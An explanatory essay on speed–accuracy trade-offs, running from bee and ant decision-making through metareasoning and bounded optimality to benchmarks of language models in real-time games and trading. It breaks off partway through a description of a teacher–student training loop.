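Without spiders, the faster bees gathered more sugar. Inspection times ranged from 0.31 to 1.31 seconds a flower. A bee with a 10% higher relative decision speed collected sugar about 20% faster, while accuracy did not predict how much a bee collected. The rewards explain why. Dark flowers yielded about 4 milligrams of sugar a visit and light ones about 0.8. A bee that chose at random would average 2.4 milligrams a visit, and one that never made a mistake would average 4. The perfectly accurate bee would therefore collect sugar faster only if its visits, including the flight, took less than two thirds longer than the random bee's.

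Accuracy became more important when spiders were present, explaining 25% of the variation in how fast the bees collected sugar, compared with 12% for speed. Most bees also gathered less than before. A 2005 theoretical study by James Burns, which used the data from the quinine experiment, had predicted that quick, inaccurate choices do best where there are no predators and slow, accurate ones do best where there are.

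The result is only suggestive. The bees set their own pace, so the fast ones may have been better foragers for other reasons. The spiders only detained their victims, whereas a real one could kill a bee. The bees also didn't switch to the better tactic when the danger appeared. In the two groups in which every flower gave sugar, the quicker bees stayed relatively quick and the more accurate ones relatively accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a colony may benefit from having both kinds, since conditions keep changing.

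The result also depends on nectar per second being the right measure. Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, made some flowers slippery and hard to handle and varied the sugar in the nectar. The bees' choices fitted the goal of collecting the most energy per unit of time, not per unit of energy spent. If energy efficiency mattered more, a different strategy could win.

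Speed can also mean how quickly an agent changes its mind. In *Bee reverse-learning behavior and intra-colony differences*, Dyer, Dorin and colleagues trained 32 honeybees to tell turquoise from a similar blue. After 60 choices, the bees were right about 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the rewarded colour three times. Some bees shifted their preference slightly after every success or failure, some made one large change after several visits, and some stuck with the first colour throughout.

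Dyer and colleagues simulated these three types on a computer. When the rewards swapped often, the bees that reacted to every result collected nectar most efficiently. When swaps were rarer, the bees that waited and then changed decisively did better, and when they were rarer still, the two types did equally well. The bees that never changed their minds did not do best in any condition. The real bees were less consistent than the simulated ones. Of the 32 real bees, only four were consistently decisive and only four consistently stuck to their first colour, while most of the others moved between strategies.

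Comparing an agent's fast answers with its slow ones is not enough to show whether speed causes errors, because some choices are easier than others. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* reports that when honeybees accepted a flower, their correct choices were faster than their incorrect ones. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that they had expected the opposite. The likely explanation is that a bee decides quickly and correctly when the evidence is clear, but hesitates when the evidence is poor and may still be wrong. More time on the same hard choice could still help the bee, so the finding does not rule out a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

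### The conditions that decide it

Whether the quick agent wins depends on how fast opportunities expire, how much damage an error does, whether the agent can undo it, and how quickly more thinking improves the answer.

Some ant colonies decide less carefully when they have less time. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009) describes ants that live in crevices in crumbling rock and often have to move. Scouts recruit other ants to inspect a promising site, and the colony starts to move in once enough ants have gathered there. If its old nest has been destroyed, the colony waits for fewer ants than it would if it were only looking for a better nest, so it decides faster but makes more mistakes.

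Quick, rough rules can do well even where some errors are terrible, provided the errors they lead to are minor. Hoverflies are harmless but have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and a predator that takes the time to tell them apart may find that the fly has gone. Chittka and colleagues suggest that a hurried predator should avoid everything that looks like a wasp. This rule is fast and often wrong, but when it is wrong the predator misses a meal rather than getting stung.

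Being able to undo a mistake has the same effect as making it less harmful. In the stopping model with λ = 1, a loss of 9 per error called for 95% accuracy. If the agent could reverse nine in ten of these errors without any loss, the average loss per error would be 0.9 and the optimal accuracy would fall to about 74%. A programmer can safely experiment with a file if they can restore yesterday's version, but can't safely delete the only copy. The worst errors also remove the agent from every later contest, which matters most when it has to bet repeatedly.

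After a point, more thought often doesn't improve the answer. According to Chittka and colleagues, honeybees identify the strongest smells with high accuracy after a fifth of a second, but with the weakest ones they keep improving for up to a full second. A bee that takes longer over a strong smell is no more accurate. Similarly, in the contest between rules for comparing cities, looking up more clues hardly improved the answers.

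An agent rarely knows these quantities when it starts, so it has to estimate, while it is thinking, whether more thinking is worth the delay. Making that estimate also takes time. The problem of deciding how much to reason, and about what, is called metareasoning.

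## What is the best way to reason when time is limited?

The main reply to the claim that quick agents beat rational ones is that a rational agent takes into account the time and other resources its own thinking uses. If a better answer would take more of these than it is worth, the rational choice is to stop at a rough one, and a reasoner that keeps going is making a mistake.

### Putting a price on thought

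In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, that of the ideal reasoner, from Type II. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his definition of Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Leonard Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π shows the difference. If the bet pays €10 and computing the digit would cost €50 in computer time, the Type II reasoner guesses and wins €1 on average.

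Good later suggested avoiding the paradox that Savage feared by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but withholds enough information to keep you guessing. You can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without contradicting yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a trick that changes the subject, since the uncertainty is now about a guessing game rather than the digit.

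In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave Good's idea a form that a program could use. They asked what one more step of thinking is worth:

value of computation = average value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now − cost of the delay.

The average covers everything the step might reveal. Suppose a buyer can take offer A, worth €100, or offer B, which is equally likely to be worth €130 or €50. B is worth €90 on average, so the buyer currently prefers A. An hour's checking would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the buyer would switch to B and get €130, and half the time they would stay with A and get €100, for an average of €115. The check therefore improves the choice by €15. If the hour costs €5, checking has a value of €10 and the buyer should do it. If the hour costs €20, its value is −€5 and the buyer should take A at once.

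Now suppose B is worth either €95 or €85. No result could make the buyer switch, so any check would be a waste. Thinking is worthwhile only when it might change what the agent does.

The stopping times in the previous section follow the same rule. The agent answers when the loss from expiring opportunities would exactly offset the accuracy gained by thinking a little longer.

### Deciding how long to decide

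To use the formula, the buyer has to work out what the check might reveal, which also takes time. Deciding whether that work is worth the time requires another calculation, which takes time too, and so on without end.

In Good's own example, chess, a Type II program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before its time runs out. But a program can examine even ten positions in 3.6 million different orders, and finding the best order may take far longer than the time it has for the move. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the agent's original problem.

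In practice, agents end the regress by following a rule at some level without reasoning about it. Many chess programs limit how many moves they look ahead. Others use an "anytime" algorithm, which always has an answer ready and improves it until interrupted. Russell and Wefald shorten the calculation by considering one step at a time, as if the agent had to act immediately after it.

Looking only one step ahead can make a buyer stop too early. Let A again be worth €100, but let B be worth €40 plus two bonuses, each equally likely to be €0 or €40. Checking a bonus costs €1. If the buyer checks one and finds €40, B is worth €100 on average, which only ties with A. One check therefore appears to gain nothing, and a buyer who follows the one-step rule won't make it. But if both bonuses are €40, B is worth €120, which is €20 more than A. This happens a quarter of the time, so full information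 is worth €5 on average. The checks cost only €1.50 on average, because the buyer stops if the first bonus is €0. A buyer who checks nothing therefore gives up €3.50 on average.

The true value of thinking, before subtracting its cost, lies between the value of one step and the value of complete information, here between €0 and €5. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, used this fact to build a program that learns from practice how much weight to give each bound. It does the computationally heavy learning in advance, so it has much less to work out when it faces a decision.

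The same procedure can produce heuristics. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* treats a decision as a series of small choices between gathering more information and acting, and uses machine learning to find the best policy for a given environment. A rule that looks careless may therefore be the best one once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Someone still has to find that rule, but they can do it in advance.

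### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian conclude that one should judge an agent's program rather than its individual decisions. An agent that deliberates a little wastefully on a decision fails Good's test, because a better deliberation existed. But a program that is slightly wasteful each time may still be the best the machine can run over a lifetime of decisions, because it spends almost no time choosing how to think.

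This is why bounded optimality ranks programs. Let M be a machine and E the environment, including how it punishes delay. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E),

where V is the average value of what happens when M runs l in E. Time needs no separate term, because a late action simply has worse results. A chess program that searches every line to the end picks the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long, and it carries on after its clock has run out. If that program fits on the machine at all, it is one of the candidates for l*, and under tournament rules it loses to any program that plays legal moves in time. An ideal reasoner that has to pay for its time is in the same position, and the best bounded agent beats it wherever the ideal calculation finishes too late.

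The definition guarantees that a best program exists, not that anyone can find it. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. They do find the best program for a much simpler kind of machine, which has a stock of rules, each with a known running time and a known average quality:

- With a fixed deadline, it should run the best rule that finishes in time.
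- With a fixed cost per second, it should run the rule whose quality minus its time cost is highest.
- With a deadline that could arrive at any moment, it should usually run several rules, starting with a quick one, and keep the best answer so far.

They tried the last of these on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly. The best program here combines a quick agent with a careful one, because having a rough answer in reserve makes it safer to spend time on a good one.

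### What a factor of two can hide

Since the best program is usually too hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold only in environments above a certain complexity. Computer scientists use a similarly loose standard when they count two sorting methods as equally good even though one always takes twice as long.

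The weaker standard makes general results possible. Russell and Subramanian describe a "universal" program that works for any deadline. It runs a program designed for a one-second deadline, then ones designed for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If those programs are optimal, the universal program can match one designed for the actual deadline by running on a machine at most four times as fast.

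One of their examples shows how much the factor of four matters. An agent has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random within ten seconds. An agent that knows this can run the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule. Its answer has quality 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, so its average quality is 0.25. The universal program runs the 2-second rule twice and then starts the 7-second rule, which would finish at 11 seconds, after any possible deadline. On the same machine, it averages 0.16, about a third less than the informed agent. On a machine four times as fast, it would average 0.55.

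In a race, being slower can mean losing every time. If two equally accurate agents work at a regular pace and one is half as fast, the slower one never wins. If their finishing times are random, as when searching for a fault in a machine, the slower one wins a third of the races and has about a 14% chance of winning most of a series of nine. An agent a quarter as fast as its rival, also with random finishing times, wins a fifth of the races and has about a 2% chance of winning most of the nine.

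Without a direct rival, the same handicap does much less damage. In the stopping model, if opportunities last one minute on average and a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, an agent that thinks half as fast as another averages 0.25 per opportunity, compared with 0.38 for the faster agent. If the problem never expires, the slower agent just finishes later. The asymptotic standard is therefore useful to a designer who wants to know whether a method is basically sound, but it is a poor guide to which agent will win. A faster machine makes up for the slowdown only if the rival doesn't get one too.

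The best program for an agent also depends on its rivals, because they are part of its environment. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains by cheating, but two players who cooperate both do better than two who cheat. Unbounded players who know how many rounds they will play cheat throughout, because cheating is the better choice in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. A theorem that the mathematician Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 shows that mostly cooperative play can be stable between machines with limited memory. Roughly, each machine has to use its memory to follow a complicated pattern and has too little left to count down to the final round. Two bounded agents can therefore score higher in this game than two ideal ones.

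### Why have two systems?

Many psychologists describe human thinking as a mix of two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and error-prone, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and more accurate. Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths asked whether a bounded-optimal agent would also have two such systems. Their work belongs to resource-rational analysis, which explains human thinking as the best use of limited time and memory.

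In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) suppose that an agent escapes the regress of reasoning about how to reason by choosing from a short menu of systems, each of which does a different amount of computing. A longer menu is more likely to include a system that suits the task, but choosing from it takes longer. They simulated this trade-off for a single choice between two alternatives and for planning a series of moves with uncertain results. The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how long it took to choose between systems. Where two were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other was slow but accurate.

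*A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) extended this work. It found a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair of systems is one that doesn't deliberate at all and one that deliberates to reach a higher expected accuracy.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two factors work. Nine in ten decisions are minor, and an error on one loses 1 point. The tenth is serious, and an error on it loses 100 points. The fast system errs 30% of the time and takes negligible time. The slow system errs 5% of the time, and its delay loses 2 points per decision. An agent with both systems uses the fast one for minor decisions and the slow one for serious ones.

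| The agent has | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|
| Only the fast system | 3.27 |
| Only the slow system | 2.55 |
| Both, and choosing is free | 0.97 |
| Both, and choosing costs 1 | 1.97 |
| Both, and choosing costs 2 | 2.97 |

If every decision were minor, the agent would do best with the fast system alone. The second system is useful because the stakes vary. With these numbers, it stops being useful when the cost of telling serious decisions from minor ones reaches about 1.6. Below that cost, an agent with only the fast system does worse than the best agent, even though the best agent makes 90% of its decisions with the fast system.

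The slow system can step in after the fast one has chosen. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), the fast System 1 picks whatever is easiest to choose, and the slow System 2 overrides that choice only if it isn't good enough. The resulting behaviour solves a single optimisation problem for a bounded agent.

This does not show that the brain contains two separate systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul, who object that the supposed features of each system do not always occur together in experiments. A process can be fast but deliberate, or slow but automatic. Milli and her colleagues' result still holds, because it requires only two procedures that differ in speed and accuracy.

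### When imitating the ideal wastes time

Researchers who study resource rationality often start with the answer a Bayesian reasoner with unlimited resources would give, then look for ways a limited mind could approximate it. They usually propose sampling, in which the mind imagines a few cases that fit the evidence and goes by what happens in most of them. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that approximating the ideal is not always the best use of limited resources.

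Sometimes an exact answer takes less computation than an approximate one. One of Davis's examples is a program that flips a coin, then rolls a three-sided die if the coin lands heads and a six-sided one if it lands tails. Suppose the die shows a 1 and we want the probability that the coin landed heads. With a fair coin, there are only nine possible histories to list, and the answer is exactly two thirds. A sampler would run the program repeatedly and keep only the runs that end in a 1, which is about one run in four. To get the typical error down to three percentage points, it would need about 250 such runs, or 1,000 in all. If the program flipped a hundred coins, there would be far too many histories to list, and sampling could easily be the better method.

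Dagum and Luby's theorems show that even approximate Bayesian inference is sometimes intractable. When an agent has the resources for it, another method may still be better. Davis cites work by the philosopher Thomas Icard in which non-Bayesian heuristics outperform approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

Davis also argues that a bounded agent should choose how to represent a problem as well as how to solve it. For example, an observer predicting the next step of someone walking through a shopping mall could work out what the person wants to buy and plan a route to it, or could just remember that people who come in by this door usually turn left. The remembered script takes much less computation and may predict just as well, but it is useless in an airport, where knowing what the person wants still helps. An agent that has to handle many kinds of problem may therefore need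 the richer model, even if a script would do better on any one of them.

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about what rationality requires of people. Some theories of ideal rationality ask what a person would believe if an angel in their head did all the calculating. Thorstad replies that what people ought to do depends on the limits of their minds, just as it depends on the limits of their bodies. For example, nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and it can be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train.

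Thorstad focuses on the process of inquiry. A theory that requires people to believe immediately whatever their evidence supports doesn't account for how long they may deliberate. To work that out, we first have to ask how it is reasonable to deliberate, and then how long deliberating that way takes. Thorstad thinks the reasonable process is often a heuristic, because it may take much less time or effort for nearly the same accuracy, the alternative may be beyond the person's ability, or the heuristic may be more accurate.

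Some shortcuts are still irrational. A heuristic that works well in one environment can fail in another, so Thorstad asks in which environments it is rational and rejects the question of whether it is rational in general. What is rational also depends on the agent. Someone who can think longer and harder than others may be required to do so. An agent moved to a faster machine would face a higher standard, and it might be careless to keep using a rule that was rational on its old hardware.

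Thorstad also holds that the best available process can lead to beliefs that contradict each other or break the laws of probability. Avoiding these faults might take a method so slow that using it would be irrational. Inconsistent beliefs are therefore not enough to show that an agent reasons badly, let alone that it would lose to a consistent one.

### Can a simple rule also be more accurate?

So far simple rules have won by saving time. The city-size competition that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein held in 1996 is famous because a simple rule seemed to save time without losing accuracy. The competition used German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and gave nine yes-or-no clues about each, such as whether it was the national capital, had a university or lay on an intercity railway line. Some clues were much more useful than others. Being the capital always identified the larger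 city, while whether a city was in the former East Germany was hardly better than a coin toss.

Take the Best, which stops at the first clue that separates two cities, did about as well as multiple regression. It looked up about six clues per pair, while regression used ten, counting whether the contestant recognised the city as a clue.

A rule can ignore clues without losing accuracy if those clues cannot change the answer. Suppose the best weights for four clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first clue favours Hamburg, the other three together can add only 7 for Cologne, so Hamburg wins whatever they indicate. Take the Best then reaches the same answer as the full sum, but sooner. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3, Take the Best would often be wrong.

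That explains a tie, but not how a rule could win by ignoring information. The 1996 competition could not settle this, because the methods were scored on the same cities they had used to rank or weigh the clues. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a better test in 1999, with 20 problems that included house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the cases and was then tested on the other half. On the cases it had learned from, regression was right 77% of the time and Take the Best 75%. On the new cases, regression fell to 68% and Take the Best only to 71%, although Take the Best looked up an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

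Regression had overfitted, which means that it had learned accidents of the first half as though they were patterns. Statisticians describe the problem by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off the method would be on average if it learned from many different samples. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias but a lot of variance, and a rigid one has the reverse.

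A driver wants to know the average travel time on each road in a district. The average across the district is 30 minutes, and individual roads typically differ from it by 2 minutes. The driver has timed each road once, and a single timing is typically off by 5 minutes because of traffic. If the driver trusts the timings, the bias is zero and the variance is 5² = 25. If the driver ignores them and always answers "30 minutes", the variance is zero and the squared bias averages 2² = 4. Ignoring the timings is much more accurate here, but it loses this advantage with more data. After 25 timings of each road, their average has a variance of only 1, while always answering "30 minutes" still gives an average squared bias of 4.

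An ideal reasoner who knew these figures would use Bayes' rule, starting at 30 minutes and moving about 14% of the way towards the single timing. This brings the error down to 3.4, lower than with either of the other methods. The simple rule therefore beats a method that gives the data too much weight, but it doesn't beat Bayesian reasoning with the right starting beliefs.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that the same holds for the famous heuristics. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, they prove that Bayesian inference turns into Take the Best or tallying, which simply counts the clues on each side, when its prior beliefs become infinitely strong. In the driver's case, always answering 30 amounts to being certain beforehand that all roads are alike. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior beliefs. In their simulations,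 models between the two extremes did best. They conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the world, and that throwing information away never helps when computation is unlimited.

The reply is convincing about accuracy, but the quick agent can still win in two ways. First, a Bayesian's prior can be wrong. If the driver believed that roads in the district typically differ by 20 minutes instead of 2, Bayes' rule would give a single timing 94% of the weight, and the error would be about 22. Someone who always answered 30 would do far better without any calculation. Second, finding the right point between the two ends of Parpart's scale takes data and time, so the cruder rule is the better program when the last bit of accuracy matters less than the delay.

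Her result is also about an agent's answers, not the steps it takes to reach them. An agent that uses Take the Best gives the same answers as a Bayesian with extreme priors, but it has no prior and multiplies no probabilities. Russell and Subramanian expected the best programs for real machines to be "rather arcane" in their details and to come mostly from learning. If they are right, the winner of a timed contest might contain nothing that resembles Bayes' rule.

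## What happens when AI systems compete while the clock runs?

In most tests of AI systems, such as maths problems or programming tasks, nothing changes until the system responds, so it loses nothing by thinking for another minute. Since 2025, several research groups have built games and simulated markets that keep changing while the system thinks. Some groups also run the same task with the clock stopped, and comparing the two results shows how many failures come from slowness and how many from poor decisions.

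The systems in these tests are mostly large language models, which write text one short piece, or token, at a time. Many are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Each token takes time, so the longer a model reasons, the later it answers.

### The same game, live and paused

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six kinds of game. The model reads a text description of the game and picks an action from a list. Until it answers, the game continues under the model's previous command. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model read the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer, the snake moved down in the meantime, and the turn ran it into a deadly decoy.

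The researchers had two models each play ten test tasks in every game. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response. Jev is a "decision model", which scores the options on a list instead of composing an answer, and it took about half a second. Each model's game score measures progress towards a fixed target, with 100 for reaching it.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
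|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (flying and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six games when they are paused but loses all six when they run. In Snake it typically took 14 seconds to answer, long enough for about twenty moves. Jev's score also fell by about half when the clock ran, and it halved again, to 6.6, when the games ran twice as fast. The researchers chose how fast each game runs (Temple runs at less than three quarters of its original speed), and GPT-6.1-sol would come out ahead if the games were slow enough.

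Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, varied the speed in finer steps. They used 100 short visual games, which a model plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the model must enter a code by clicking keys that keep moving. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth and 75% when the games paused for each action. Only the speed changed, so most of Astra's failures at normal speed came from being slow.

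Those figures are for Astra at a very high setting for reasoning effort. At the low setting, it passed 8% of the live games and 58% of the paused ones, so the extra reasoning added one percentage point on live games and 17 on paused ones. Aggarwal and Welleck also rewrote each game so that it no longer required quick action, and on those versions the extra reasoning raised the pass rate from 58% to 66%. With 100 games, a one-point gain is a single game, and an eight-point gain could be partly luck. But extra reasoning helped more when there was no time pressure, as the stopping-time model predicts.

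Some models failed mainly for reasons other than speed. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, passed 1% of the live games and 2% of the versions that need no quick action, so a faster computer would help it little. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, passed 6% of the games across all difficulty levels when they ran live and about 30% when they paused, so it would still fail most of them with unlimited time.

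For comparison, one author tried 20 of the games without having seen them before. He passed nine and averaged 2.2 minutes per game, compared with Astra's 7.2. One person and 20 games make a weak human baseline. The games may also be skewed, because copies of GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked them.

### How fast is fast enough?

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fastest model wins, using models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them tend to decide better but answer more slowly. The researchers also sped up each model by storing its numbers less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. Some loss of precision does little harm, but too much ruins the model.

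One of the two tests was a trading simulation that replayed second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each model started with $10,000. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices grew wide enough, the model had to decide whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gave better prices to models that answered sooner.

| Model | Average bits per number | Latency (milliseconds) | Return for the day |
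|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 | +17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 | +23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 | +26.5% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 | −7.3% |

The large model earned more as it got faster, until compression began to spoil its decisions. At 623 milliseconds its return fell to 12.9%, and at 558 it earned nothing. The smaller model was faster than any profitable version of the large one, but it lost money at every speed. Speeding it up increased its losses, though its fastest version lost less than the next fastest. Kang and colleagues explain that answering sooner does not help if the answers are bad, and can make the losses come faster. Compression may also have made the answers slightly worse, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of speed.

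The result covers two stocks on one day, when share prices fell sharply around the world, and the models are small by 2026 standards. The researchers also set the reward for speed themselves, making the price advantage shrink linearly with delay. The returns are therefore useful for comparing the models, but not for predicting what any of them would earn in a real market.

The other test was the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where quick reactions matter more and strategy matters less. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds won, beating a 7-billion model that took 354 and a 1.5-billion model that took 142. The smallest model made worse decisions, and it gained little from its extra speed because a character can perform only about five actions a second.

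Kang and colleagues also had compressed versions of the 3-billion model fight the uncompressed one, with 40 matches for each version. The compressed model won 29 matches at 222 milliseconds, 32 at 200, 25 at 192, and 5 at 178. The difference between 29 and 32 could easily be chance, so the exact best speed is uncertain, but performance clearly collapsed at the fastest speed.

The best-scoring models in RealtimeBench's live games also had intermediate speeds. StartLux 27B answered in 0.82 seconds and scored 16.6 on average, and Clef 27B answered in 0.65 seconds and scored 16.3. The fastest model answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while all three models that took more than a second scored below 6. Another model was also quicker than the top two, at 0.41 seconds, but scored 1.7. Among models quick enough to keep up, speed did little to predict score.

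### When the slow model still wins

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts models into a shooting game with up to four players. The game either waits for every model to answer or advances at fixed intervals, the shortest being 40 milliseconds. A character stands still until its model answers. In the cooperative level, four copies of the same model collect coins while automatic turrets fire at them. Scores run from 0 to 1.

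| Player | Typical latency (seconds) | Score when the game waits | Score with 40-millisecond steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Hand-written bot | under 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Google's Gemini is by far the best when the game waits. With the clock running, it falls behind two medium-speed models, while the two fastest collect nothing. The hand-written bot, which follows fixed rules the researchers wrote for this game, beats them all. It plays equally well at any clock speed because applying the rules takes almost no time.

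The results were different on the competitive level, where four characters fight until one is left and a poisonous zone closes in from the edges over five minutes. Players score for surviving and for defeating opponents. With 40-millisecond steps, Gemini scored 0.54, although it took about 80 steps, or 3.2 seconds, to choose each action. GPT-5.4 took 1.5 seconds and scored 0.33, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.9 seconds and scored 0.21. The two small models that answered within about a tenth of a second scored 0.12 and 0.11.

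So a model more than thirty times slower than some of its opponents beat them easily. Their speed helped them little because they played so badly. Across all the levels at this clock speed, Gemini hit a valid target with 23% of its shots, Qwen-3.5 9B with 3% and Gemma-4 E4B with none. In a second tournament, the two small models scored 0.14 each, and a player choosing actions at random scored 0.12. The bot scored 0.31 there, but this cannot be compared with Gemini's 0.54 because the opponents were different.

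The clock hurt Gemini much less in this level, where its score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, than in the cooperative one, where it fell from 0.78 to 0.04. The opponents explain this difference too, because a running clock handicaps rival models but not turrets. The small models even scored slightly higher in the live fights than in the ones that waited, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their stronger opponents getting worse. An agent in a contest therefore only needs to be hampered less by the clock than its rivals are.

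Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, so Gemini's three seconds came from running a large model and sending data over the internet, not from long deliberation. The result shows that a capable slow model can beat incapable fast ones, but not that the same model would have gained by thinking longer.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They gave Gemini a memory and let it reason in several steps before acting, which raised its latency to 5.9 seconds. In the cooperative level, this helped when the game waited for the model, helped only marginally with game steps of 250 milliseconds, and hurt with steps of 40. The same additions raised the latency of the faster Qwen-3.5 9B from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, still within a 250-millisecond step, but its score at that speed rose only from 0.00 to 0.05.

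### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Thinking for longer can make the answer itself worse, though everything so far has assumed that it doesn't. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which reasoning models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, even with no time limit.

Some of the tasks were trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant detail. In one example, someone has an apple and an orange, the prompt mentions the probability that the apple is of a particular variety, and the model has to give the number of fruits. Anthropic's Claude models were more likely to be distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were distracted less, but tended to apply a familiar solution when a question only looked like a famous problem.

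In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They sensibly relied mainly on hours of study when they reasoned only a little, but some shifted to less predictive facts when they reasoned more. This resembles the way regression overfit and lost to Take the Best. Showing the models some worked examples largely corrected the mistake.

On such tasks, an agent that stops early gives a more accurate answer as well as a faster one. But Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks of this kind, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. In the paused games, by contrast, more effort raised Astra's pass rate from 58% to 75%. Longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but there is no sign that it usually does.

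### Putting fast and slow together

A designer can run a quick model and a careful one together, as Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) did in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games, about crossing a busy road, steering a snake and cooking with a partner. Their combined system, AgileThinker, uses two DeepSeek models, V3, which answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length. R1 plans without interruption. Near the end of each game step, V3 reads the latest situation and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action.

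The combined system did fairly well with both harder games and shorter time limits, while each model alone did badly with one of them. When the researchers made the games harder without changing the time limit, the quick model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the combined system's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When they kept the difficulty the same and cut the time per step to an eighth, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and the combined system's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

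Those tests measured time in tokens. The researchers repeated the comparison with a real clock:

| Game | Quick model alone | Planner alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

In Snake, the combined system does little better than the quick model alone. The games were also slow for "real time", moving only once every six minutes, which gave a model time to generate about 8,000 tokens. Part of the combined system's advantage may come from running two models in parallel, which lets it do more computing in the same time than either model alone.

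Wen and colleagues tried cutting off the reasoning of R1, the more careful model, at the deadline. R1 then scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3, because an interrupted chain of reasoning usually contained no usable action.

Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking out of the game altogether. GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher and Jev as its student, in rounds that go like this:

1. Jev plays a set of practice tasks live, and the teacher studies where it failed.
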